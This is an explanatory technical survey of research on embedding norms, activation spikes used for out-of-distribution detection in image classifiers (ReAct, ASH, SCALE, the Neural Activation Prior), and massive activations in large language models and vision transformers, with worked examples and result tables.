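Draganov and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR and SimSiam for 512 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They measured the norm of the output used to compute the loss. The table gives average norms as a share of the average for the training photographs.

| Training set | Method | Training photographs | New photographs from the same set | Photographs from the other set |
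|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The order is the same in every row, but the gaps differ a lot. The last two columns matter most for a detector, because it has to tell new photographs of familiar kinds from unfamiliar ones. When SimCLR was trained on CIFAR-10, its embeddings of new CIFAR-10 photographs were 2.2 times as long as those of CIFAR-100 photographs. When it was trained on CIFAR-100, the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar was only 1.2. A network trained on a hundred classes may have learned many features that the ten CIFAR-10 classes share.

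Tack and colleagues measured OOD detection by training networks on a single class and treating the other classes as OOD. The norm alone had an average AUROC of 92.7% on CIFAR-10, 87.7% on the category groups of CIFAR-100 and 88.6% on 30 ImageNet classes. The cosine similarity to the nearest training photograph scored 90.1%, 86.6% and 83.2%. Multiplying the two gave 93.3%, 88.8% and 89.3%, so the norm and the similarity contain partly different information. These networks also learned to push each photograph away from rotated copies of itself, so plain SimCLR may do less well.

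Draganov and colleagues also sorted embeddings into bands by norm and classified each photograph by its nearest neighbours in angle. Accuracy rose with the norm on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for both training methods. Consensus labels from several annotators were also more accurate for photographs whose embeddings had larger norms. In a set of CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, the labellers agreed more when the norm was larger.

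Draganov and colleagues conclude that a representation's length expresses the network's confidence. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) argues that in ordinary classification, unconstrained length reflects training dynamics instead of true confidence. The two views partly agree, since Draganov and colleagues also trace length to training dynamics. But the accuracy results from Draganov and colleagues come from self-supervised networks and may not hold for ordinary classifiers.

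These results also do not isolate the effect of frequency. CIFAR-10 has the same number of photographs in each class, and training normally uses each photograph once per pass. Differences in length between the representations of training photographs therefore can't come from how often training used each one. Draganov and colleagues attribute these differences to the frequency of features that photographs share, which is much harder to measure.

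### From training photographs to unseen ones

The derivation assumes that each embedding can move independently of the others. This is true for a table that stores a separate vector for each item, such as the token embeddings in *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026). That paper uses the same argument to show that normalising token embeddings during training makes the stored vectors grow at every step.

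An image network computes all its embeddings with the same weights instead of storing them in such a table, so an update for one photograph also moves the embeddings of others, and those movements need not be perpendicular to the embeddings they change. Suppose an update adds (0, 0.5) to the embedding (1, 0), and the same weight change adds (0, 0.5) to two other embeddings of length 1. The embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 1.3), with length 1.43, and (0.6, −0.8) becomes (0.6, −0.3), with length 0.67.

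Real networks do depart from the derivation in this way. Draganov and colleagues found that SimSiam embeddings can shrink during training even without weight decay, which they attribute to the shared weights. With the usual weight decay, embeddings shrank gradually under both methods. The preceding workshop paper, *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024), reports an average SimCLR embedding norm on CIFAR-10 of 16.4 without weight decay and 0.41 with the weight decay setting that gave the best accuracy. In such a network, familiar representations can lengthen only relative to unfamiliar ones. Updates may offset part of the shrinkage for familiar inputs, but the derivation does not prove that they do.

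One intervention in a real network supports the derivation. Draganov and colleagues multiplied each embedding's gradient by the embedding's length, which cancels the 1/‖z₁‖ factor that slows growth. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10 with the Adam optimiser, the norm of the SimCLR embeddings was 174.8, compared with 81.0 in ordinary training.

For OOD detection, the larger difficulty is that the number of updates can't explain why norms differ among unseen photographs, since these receive none. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the relative norm was 0.93 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.42 for CIFAR-100 photographs. This difference must come from how the shared weights generalise.

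The table shows roughly how much is left to explain. In that network, the average norm drops by 0.58 from training photographs to CIFAR-100 photographs, but only 0.07 of that drop separates training photographs from new ones in the same set. With SimSiam trained on CIFAR-100, the corresponding share is 0.35 out of 0.57. Much of the length there therefore reflects whether a photograph was in the training set. Park and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in networks trained on random labels, whose norms were large only for memorised photographs.

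The alignment account could supply the missing step. If updates strengthen the weights along directions that many training photographs share, a new photograph would also get a long embedding if it had the same features, but not otherwise. Draganov and colleagues do not prove any such result, and they leave open what bounds could connect the norm to an input's dissimilarity from the training data or to the accuracy of its classification.

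Tack and colleagues suggest another cause that also relies on shared features. They suspect that a network can make two embeddings similar more easily by lengthening them than by removing the difference between them. The embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Doubling the part they share gives (6, 1) and (6, −1), which are just as far apart but have a similarity of 0.95. A network that strengthens a shared feature would also lengthen the embeddings of new photographs that contain it. Smaller training steps should weaken the growth that Draganov and colleagues derive but need not weaken this effect, so varying the step size could help to separate the two.

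### Frequency within the training set

The confidence account explains an embedding's length by how clearly the network distinguishes the input from other classes, and the alignment account explains it by how well the input aligns with the directions that the weights amplify. Neither directly predicts a difference in length between two training classes that are equally easy to recognise and equally well aligned. The update account predicts that the class that appears more often in training should have longer embeddings. A norm detector could therefore misclassify a rare kind of input as unfamiliar even though it was in the training set.

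The simulation with four unequal classes is Draganov and colleagues' direct evidence for this prediction. They also trained networks on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with class sizes falling from 5,000 photographs to about 130. Dividing all the initial weights by 9, which makes the embeddings short from the start, raised SimSiam's accuracy from 47.0% to 61.7%. On the balanced set, after longer training, the same change raised accuracy only from 88.1% to 88.4%. They take the larger gain on the unbalanced set as a sign that unequal class frequencies make embedding lengths more uneven and so disrupt training. That is plausible, but the accuracy gains are only indirect evidence about the norms of rare classes.

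Ordinary classifiers can show the reverse pattern. In *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, Hasegawa and Sato (2023) trained networks with cross-entropy on unbalanced sets of photographs, then measured the length of the average feature vector for each class's training photographs. With weight decay, the averages for the most common classes were between a half and a fifth as long as those for the rarest. Without weight decay, length was almost unrelated to class size.

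This does not contradict the derivation, because cross-entropy in these networks depends on length as well as direction, but the frequency effect can't be assumed for ordinary classifiers. The reversed pattern was also absent from the test photographs, so the lengths of training vectors are a poor guide to the lengths a detector would encounter. A better test of the prediction would be to train a network on cosine similarity, showing it one of two equally easy classes more often than the other, and then compare the norms for new photographs from each class.

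## Activation spikes in a few units: which inputs cause them

A layer's norm combines the activations of all its units, so it doesn't show which units responded. An activation spike is a response in one unit, or at one place in an image, that is much larger than the others in its layer for that input. These spikes change from image to image, unlike the massive activations of language models, which are nearly constant. Two studies of image classifiers seem to disagree about which images cause spikes. One found stronger peaks on ID images, while the other found outsized activations on OOD images.

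### Peaks within a channel

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2024) compares the largest response in each channel's grid with the grid's average, at the layer just before average pooling. The network was a DenseNet, a common convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) images were textures. In most channels, CIFAR-10 photographs had clearly higher maxima than textures with the same average response.

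They call the pattern the Neural Activation Prior. They argue that it arises because each channel learns to detect some feature of the training images and responds strongly at the few places where that feature appears. An OOD image is unlikely to contain the feature, so it rarely produces such a peak.

Average pooling erases the difference between one strong response and several weak ones. Suppose a channel has four positions, with responses of (8, 0, 0, 0) to a photograph of a familiar object and (2, 2, 2, 2) to a texture. Both average 2, so a norm taken after pooling can't tell them apart, and neither can the later layers, which receive only the average. The FeatureNorm score of Yu and colleagues can, because it takes an l2 norm within each channel before pooling, which gives 8 for the photograph and 4 for the texture.

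Wan and colleagues' score compares the peak with the average directly:

S(x) = (1/C) Σ [max(Aⱼ) / (mean(Aⱼ) + ε)]²,

where Aⱼ is the grid of channel j, C is the number of channels and ε is a constant, set to 1, that prevents division by zero. The first grid contributes (8/3)², or about 7.1, and the second (2/3)², or about 0.4.

The table compares this score with the energy score and a weighted geometric mean of the two. The CIFAR networks are DenseNets, and the ImageNet network is a MobileNetV2.

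| Training set | AUROC, energy | AUROC, peak score | AUROC, both | FPR95, energy | FPR95, peak score | FPR95, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 85.9% | 92.8% | 68.3% | 54.9% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet | 84.9% | 83.1% | 91.8% | 62.4% | 49.9% | 34.1% |

The peak score alone gives mixed results, but combining the two scores works much better than using either one. The combined results are somewhat inflated, because Wan and colleagues report the weights that gave the highest AUROC on these same OOD sets. But the choice of weight can't explain the whole gain, since on CIFAR-10 all nine mixtures they tried had a higher AUROC than either score alone.

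In the ImageNet tests, adding the peak score to energy helped most on textures, cutting FPR95 from 58.1% to 11.7%. On the scenes in Places, FPR95 fell only from 69.4% to 55.2%. Wan and colleagues suspect that a texture causes weak responses across the grid, so its average resembles that of a photograph with one strong peak. The peaks also depend on depth. In the first layers of the DenseNet, the curves for ID and OOD images crossed, and the two groups separated clearly only towards the end of the network.

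Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the gap between ID images and textures was consistently larger in the channel maxima than in the channel averages. But the maximum isn't always the most useful statistic. On Swin-B, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 69.1% with channel averages, 66.7% with maxima, and 37.2% with each channel's standard deviation added to its average.

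### Outsized units after pooling

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) studied the vector produced by pooling in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They calculated the average activation of each of the vector's 2,048 units over ImageNet photographs and over photographs from iNaturalist. The averages were nearly the same from unit to unit for ImageNet but varied widely for iNaturalist, where a few units had very high averages.

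These few units can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Suppose an ID image has activations (1.3, 1, 0.9, 0.8) and an OOD image has (3.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). Both have an l1 norm of 4, and if every weight for the top class is 1, both have a top logit of 4. ReAct replaces every activation above a limit c with c. With c = 1.5, the ID logit stays at 4 and the OOD logit drops to 2.2.

In the paper's opening example, clipping cut FPR95 on iNaturalist from 55.72% to 20.38%. Averaged over four OOD sets, FPR95 fell from 58.4% to 31.4%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. These results use the 90th percentile of ID activations as the limit. A limit at the 65th percentile made detection worse than no clipping, with an FPR95 of 74.6%, because it also removed much of the ID signal. The benefit was small on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 32.9%.

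The plot of unit averages probably exaggerates the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a unit that responds strongly to a few of them can still have an ordinary average. A set of only plants and animals is less varied, and the averages for a single ImageNet class might look just as uneven. The improvement from clipping is better evidence because clipping acts on each image separately.

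Sun and colleagues also explain mathematically why clipping works. If out-of-distribution activations vary more than in-distribution ones, or have a longer tail of high values, clipping lowers their average more. They take the long tail from their measurements, so this doesn't explain why the tail exists.

They suggest batch normalisation as a cause of the tail. At test time, it subtracts each unit's average over the training images and divides by its standard deviation. If a unit has a training average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an OOD image that gives it a value of 4 produces (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4, which is very high. If the OOD images average 4, subtracting their own average instead would give 0.

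When Sun and colleagues used averages and variances from a batch of OOD images instead, the outsized activations disappeared. The AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. The disappearance supports their explanation, but the AUROC is less informative because ID and OOD images went through differently adjusted versions of the network, which could itself help to separate them.

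Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, because the same uneven pattern appeared in networks trained with weight normalisation and group normalisation. Clipping lowered their average FPR95 by 23.5 and 14.7 points, respectively. Group normalisation calculates its statistics from each image, so it has no stored training averages that could differ from the new image's statistics.

### Whether the two findings conflict

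The two studies measured different things.

| | Neural Activation Prior | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the network | before average pooling | after average pooling |
| Values compared | positions within one channel | units across the layer |
| Statistic | each grid's maximum relative to its average | each unit's average over a set of images |
| Main example | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 against textures | ResNet-50, ImageNet against iNaturalist |
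| More uneven for | ID images | OOD images |

Both patterns can occur in the same channel. A familiar photograph might produce activations of (8, 0, 0, 0) across four positions, and an unfamiliar one (4, 4, 4, 4). The familiar photograph has the higher peak, but the unfamiliar one has the larger activation after average pooling, 4 against 2.

Results from a single network suggest that the two patterns coexist. On the ImageNet MobileNetV2, FPR95 was 62.4% for energy alone, 45.0% with ReAct, 34.1% with the peak score and 31.5% with both. Each method helped, but ReAct added little to the peak score, and on CIFAR-10 it added nothing. Neither study traced ReAct's outsized units back to their grids, so it is unclear whether they come from weak responses spread over the whole image or from strong peaks in the wrong channels. Such peaks would contradict Wan and colleagues' explanation but not their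 measurements, which concern most channels, not all.

### Pruning and scaling

ReAct lowers the highest activations. Activation shaping, or ASH, removes the lowest ones, yet it also improves detection. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set a large share of each image's activations to zero, often 90%, and then treated the rest in one of three ways:

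- ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the total equals the total before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by eʳ, where r is the total before pruning divided by the total after it.

The network then computes its logits and energy score from the altered vector. Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation for why the method works and ended their paper by asking others for one. Replacing the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10 still gave an AUROC of 90.8%, compared with 86.2% for the unaltered energy score.

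Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, credit the scaling rather than the pruning. Their method, SCALE, calculates r in the same way but multiplies the whole vector by eʳ without pruning.

The ID and OOD vectors in the ReAct example each sum to 4. Keeping only the top two activations reduces the sums to 2.3 for the ID image and 3.6 for the OOD image, so pruning alone makes the OOD image look more familiar than the ID image. The values of r are 4/2.3 = 1.74 and 4/3.6 = 1.11, which give scaling factors exp(r) of 5.7 and 3.0. ASH-S applies these factors to the pruned activations, which gives totals of about 13.1 for the ID image and 10.9 for the OOD image. SCALE applies them to all the activations, which gives a wider gap, with totals of about 22.8 and 12.2.

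SCALE and ReAct thus both rely on activation being spread unevenly across units. When a few units supply most of an OOD vector's total, ReAct's clipping removes more of that total and SCALE's multiplication increases it less. The table gives averages over the same four OOD sets for an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Method, with the energy score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.2% | 58.4% |
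| ReAct | 93.0% | 31.4% |
| ASH-P | 89.0% | 50.3% |
| ASH-B | 95.1% | 22.7% |
| ASH-S | 95.1% | 22.8% |
| SCALE | 95.7% | 20.1% |

SCALE also leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, because multiplying the whole vector by a positive number does not normally change which class comes first. Xu and colleagues report that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more, but in the table ASH-P, which only prunes, did better than the unaltered network, which fits poorly with the claim that pruning only does harm. ASH-B is another difficulty, because it matches ASH-S without the exponential factor and flattens peaks much as ReAct does. ASH-B does restore the original total, which is a mild form of scaling, so scaling may partly explain its results, but probably not fully.

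Xu and colleagues' proof assumes that in-distribution activations have a higher average relative to their spread than out-of-distribution activations. If the spread is the same, a higher average makes the values more alike in proportion to their size, so the largest few make up a smaller share of the total. Familiar images can therefore have a larger l1 norm than unfamiliar ones while depending less on their largest units.

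Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this assumption in four standard benchmark set-ups and found that it failed in three. In those three, pruning separated the images better than scaling across a broad range of pruning levels. SCALE lowered the energy score's AUROC from 90.0% to 85.2% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, although it raised the AUROC from 84.0% to 90.4% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Even so, *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which proposes its own scaling method, repeats the earlier conclusion that pruning makes detection worse.

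Scaling can fail badly when activations may be negative, as in most transformers. For (3, 0.5, −1, −2), the total is 0.5 and the top two sum to 3.5, so r is 0.14. With ReLU, r is always at least 1. Guglielmo and Masana found an AUROC of 22.7% for ASH-S on a vision transformer, against 72.4% for the unaltered energy score. On Swin-B, Hassan and colleagues found AUROCs of 16.5% for ASH-S and 28.5% for SCALE. *CORE* (2026) gives a related reason, that ASH relies on only a few activations being strong, whereas layer normalisation spreads a transformer's activations more evenly.

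Even for convolutional networks, the gains depend on the setup. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) added ReAct and ASH-S to nine existing scores. ASH-S made little difference on average, and ReAct increased the average error of every score, though it helped in some CIFAR-100 tests. The study altered the activations before the last pooling layer instead of after it, so its findings do not directly contradict the original results.

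Guglielmo and Masana's own method removes differences in activation size between images but keeps each image's ranking of units by activation. It sorts an image's activations and replaces the largest with the average largest activation of ID images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values in a different order, and therefore the same norm. The energy score's AUROC still rose from 84.0% to 86.6% on the ResNet-50 and from 72.4% to 81.5% on the vision transformer. The order of the units evidently contains information about familiarity that a norm discards.

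### Missing familiar features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose an explanation for several of these findings. They argue that scores such as the maximum logit work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network learns detectors for patterns that help it recognise its training classes. A new kind of object activates fewer of these detectors, so every class gets a lower logit.

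Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with activations above 1. Images of the known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the other four classes had about six. The negative-aware norm includes an l0 term because in-distribution images have fewer active units. This seems to contradict Dietterich and Guyer's result, but l0 counts even the weakest activations, and their pattern did not hold for the smallest ones.

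A second experiment tested whether the missing activations come from the object itself. It used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with the objects outlined, and treated eight classes as known and seven as new. Dietterich and Guyer blurred the object in each known-class photograph and recorded how each feature's activation changed. A feature that weakened must have responded to the presence of something in the object, and one that strengthened must have responded to its absence. They also sorted the features by whether their weight for the class was positive or negative.

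In the new-class image with the lowest maximum logit, the logit was about 7.5 below what the average known image would give. The four groups of features contributed to this drop as follows:

| Feature | Weight for the class | Contribution to the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to presence | positive | 6.23 |
| Responds to absence | negative | 1.11 |
| Responds to presence | negative | 0.13 |
| Responds to absence | positive | 0.05 |

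The first group accounted for nearly all the variation across the 857 new-class images, not just the one extreme image. The third group contributed almost nothing, although new objects could have lowered the logits by strongly activating features with negative weights, which would have been a sign of novelty.

Dietterich and Guyer also drew three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that hiding a familiar object should make it look new to the network. The maximum logit separated photographs of known and new objects with an AUROC of 0.671, which fell to 0.540, close to guessing, after they blurred the known objects. Another was that training on more classes should make new objects easier to detect by creating more specialised features. Adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes to the training of a ten-class network raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

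They also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score, because the maximum logit considers only the features relevant to each class. It did in all their tests, scoring 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. Of the three results, this is the weakest evidence for the hypothesis, because scaling the vectors to length 1 has since made a version of the Mahalanobis score one of the best detectors on ImageNet.

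The hypothesis fits the Neural Activation Prior well, because a missing peak means that a familiar feature is missing. ReAct's units with unusually large activations show that missing features don't explain every case. On some OOD images, a few detectors for familiar patterns respond too strongly, which masks the lack of response from others. Clipping limits how much those few detectors can add to a logit, so the missing features have more effect on it.

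### A familiar object in an unfamiliar picture

A detector that relies only on missing familiar features should fail when an image contains both a familiar object and a new one. Suppose a classifier trained to recognize cats and dogs is given a photograph of a cat beside an airplane. A channel that responds to cats' ears might output (8, 0, 0, 0) for a cat alone, (1, 1, 1, 1) for an airplane alone and (8, 1, 1, 1) for both.

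| Picture | Average after pooling | Maximum ÷ (average + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 2.67 |
| Airplane | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cat and airplane | 2.75 | 2.13 |

The mixed picture has an even higher average than the cat, and its peak ratio is much closer to the cat's than to the airplane's. ReAct would help little, because the cat's activations are genuine and within the normal range. Dietterich and Guyer reach the same conclusion by arguing that the familiar object activates its usual features, so the maximum logit stays high and the new object goes unnoticed.

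They did not test this case, and they removed all photographs with several objects from the PASCAL data so that each image would have a single label. Whether accepting the mixed picture is a mistake also depends on the task. "Cat" is a correct label for it, but a system that has to detect anything unexpected would miss the airplane.

A single new object can cause a similar failure if it shares enough features with a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to confidently mistake new categories for known ones that they closely resemble.

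For pictures with several objects, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. The airplane would then get its own low score, provided the object finder recognises it as an object. They therefore also propose training a general detector of interesting image content. If this detector picked out a region that activated few of the classifier's learned features, the region would probably contain something new.

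## Massive activations in language models: what they are

Unlike the spikes in image classifiers, the massive activations of language models hardly change from one input to the next. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave them their name and a rough numerical definition. At each layer, a model's hidden state is a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. A value in this table is a massive activation if

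- its absolute value is above 100, and
- it is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in the hidden state.

LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per token. A ten-token sentence gives about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four are massive. In one hidden state, the five largest values had sizes of 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and the median was 0.2. The first four meet both conditions, but the fifth, although above 100, is only about 785 times the median.

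### Coordinates, tokens and layers

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first token that is a full stop or newline. If a text has neither, it has just two massive activations, both at the starting token.

Sun and colleagues ran a range of models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In every model, massive activations appeared in a few fixed coordinates, but the tokens where they appeared differed between models.

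| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| Starting token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| Starting token and first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
| Starting token, punctuation, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested every token in a model's vocabulary in first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, and the share was at least 98.4% in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had stayed close to their random starting values, probably because the characters seldom appeared in training. Tokens that produced massive activations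 in first position rarely did so later in a text.

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear just as suddenly at layer 4. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their appearance to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward block. A massive activation stays in the residual stream until a later layer adds a value of opposite sign. In Phi-2 and OPT, by contrast, the values build up over many layers, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025).

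Fine-tuning for chat left the positions and sizes of massive activations largely unchanged in the LLaMA2 and Mistral models that Sun and colleagues examined. In Mixtral, however, they disappeared from newline tokens.

### Setting them to zero and to their mean

Over 100 texts, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the size of the average, compared with about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. An ordinary activation's standard deviation is often larger than its average. But 141 is still about 700 times the size of a typical activation in LLaMA2-7B, so the variation could carry information.

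Sun and colleagues tested this by setting the massive activations either to zero or to their averages over other texts, at the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run as usual. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 5, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

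| Model | Change | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these five tests, so zeroing as few as four values destroyed the model's abilities. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which did no harm. The control is weak because zeroing a value of 0.2 is a far smaller change than zeroing a value of 2,500.

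The second intervention replaced each massive activation with its average, which removed any information it might carry about the particular text, and the models did just as well. Sun and colleagues conclude that these values work like the bias b in the formula Wx + b, a constant that the network needs but that does not depend on the input.

They also suggest why a model would store constants at these tokens. Every text has a starting token, and every later token can draw on it. Full stops and words like "of" carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors loses little information. These explanations are plausible, but the two interventions do not test them.

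### Attention to the same tokens

A constant at one or two tokens can affect the whole text only if other tokens attend to it. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the two tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onwards, immediately after those activations appear. Before the softmax, attention scores are slightly positive for these two tokens and negative for most pairs of ordinary tokens. For example, if the two tokens each had a score of 1 and 20 ordinary tokens each had a score of −4, the two would get 2e/(2e + 20e⁻⁴), or about 94%, of the attention.

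RMSNorm, which rescales each token's vector before attention, helps explain how these tokens come to act as constants. The four massive activations listed earlier pair up as 2,622 with 1,547 and 802 with 477. Suppose the larger pair belongs to the starting token and the smaller to the full stop.

| Token | Two largest sizes | Root mean square of the vector | Two largest sizes after division | A typical 0.2 after division |
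|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 47.6 | 55 and 33 | 0.004 |
| Full stop | 802 and 477 | 14.6 | 55 and 33 | 0.014 |

The two vectors differ greatly in length, but after the division they are almost identical, and nearly every coordinate except the two special ones is close to zero. This also explains why replacing the massive activations with their averages is harmless. If both values in a pair rise by 5%, the division cancels the rise.

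Attention then computes a value vector v for each token and adds these vectors up, weighted by the attention p that each token receives. Sun and colleagues split the sum into two parts:

attention output = Σ pᵢvᵢ over tokens with massive activations + Σ pᵢvᵢ over all other tokens.

In LLaMA2-7B, the first part was nearly the same for every token that received it, and within a layer it was also very similar across texts. It therefore acts as a bias added to the attention output.

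If models create massive activations to obtain such a bias, providing one directly should make the activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which each attention head had an extra key vector and value vector that were learned and did not depend on the text. A key determines how much attention a token attracts. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but had no massive activations. Graphcore Research notes in its summary, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, that some values above 100 remained.

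Three simpler changes failed to remove the massive activations: adding a key and value fixed at zero, adding a learned coordinate to the queries and keys, and adding a learned constant directly to the attention output. The last failure counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the model only needs a constant in its attention output, because that change supplied one.

Adding the extra vectors also does not work in every model. Owen and colleagues reproduced the successful result in GPT-2, but in a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, the largest activation was 1,512 with the vectors and 1,416 without them. Later studies also dispute whether attention needs massive activations to concentrate on these tokens.

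### Image transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in large models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. As in language models, there were very few of them, they occupied fixed coordinates, and their values were much the same for every image. But they appeared only in later layers, and the patches where they appeared varied from image to image.

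Setting the two largest massive activations to zero in the CLIP model reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 59.8%, while setting them to their means left it at 75.5%. The loss from zeroing them is serious but much milder than the collapse in LLaMA2.

Some versions of DINOv2 have registers, extra learned tokens that do not correspond to any patch. Their designers proposed that registers collect information about the whole image. In the largest of these models, the massive activations appeared only in one register. Sun and colleagues replaced all the registers at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, which removed any information about the particular image. Classification accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in three smaller ones, so the registers seem to work as constants, at least for classification.

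A large masked autoencoder, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had no massive activations. Instead, its coordinate 927 was large at every token.

### One value, one coordinate or a whole vector

Coordinate 927 is an outlier feature, which researchers often confuse with a massive activation. The invented hidden state below illustrates both, along with the feature norm that earlier sections used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

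| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2,500 | 8 | 0.3 | 2,500 |
| bridge | 0.2 | 7 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| collapsed | 0.5 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.0 |

The massive activation is the single value 2,500. Coordinate 2 is an outlier feature because it is unusually large at all three tokens. The feature norm is the length of a whole row, treated as a vector, so each token has its own.

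Sun and colleagues looked for outlier features with an established test, which counts a coordinate as an outlier feature if its size exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found ten outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them was a coordinate with massive activations. Massive activations at two of 4,096 tokens cover only 0.05% of tokens, far below the 6% threshold, so they could never make a coordinate pass on their own. The result therefore mainly shows that coordinates 1415 and 2533 are not unusually large at other tokens.

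Outlier features and massive activations also seem to have different origins. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, trace outlier features mainly to normalisation steps, whose learned weights enlarge certain coordinates for every token. They find that massive activations start in the feed-forward blocks.

Distinguishing massive activations from the feature norm matters most when detecting unfamiliar inputs, because detection requires a norm that varies with familiarity. At the starting token of LLaMA2-7B, the norm is about √(2,557² + 1,507²), or 2,968, and almost all of it comes from two values that vary by a few per cent. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B. After the massive activation formed, the token's vector kept a stable length through the middle layers and pointed in nearly the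 same direction for different inputs. A large norm at such a token therefore mostly reflects the token's position or type, and any score that pools norms over tokens has to account for this.

### Newer model families

Massive activations remain common in newer models, but their size varies greatly. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts and counted 20 of the models as having massive activations. The table shows a selection, with the ratio of each model's listed peak to the median for the token where that peak occurs.

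| Model | Peak | Median for that token | Ratio | Counted as having massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,849 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | no |
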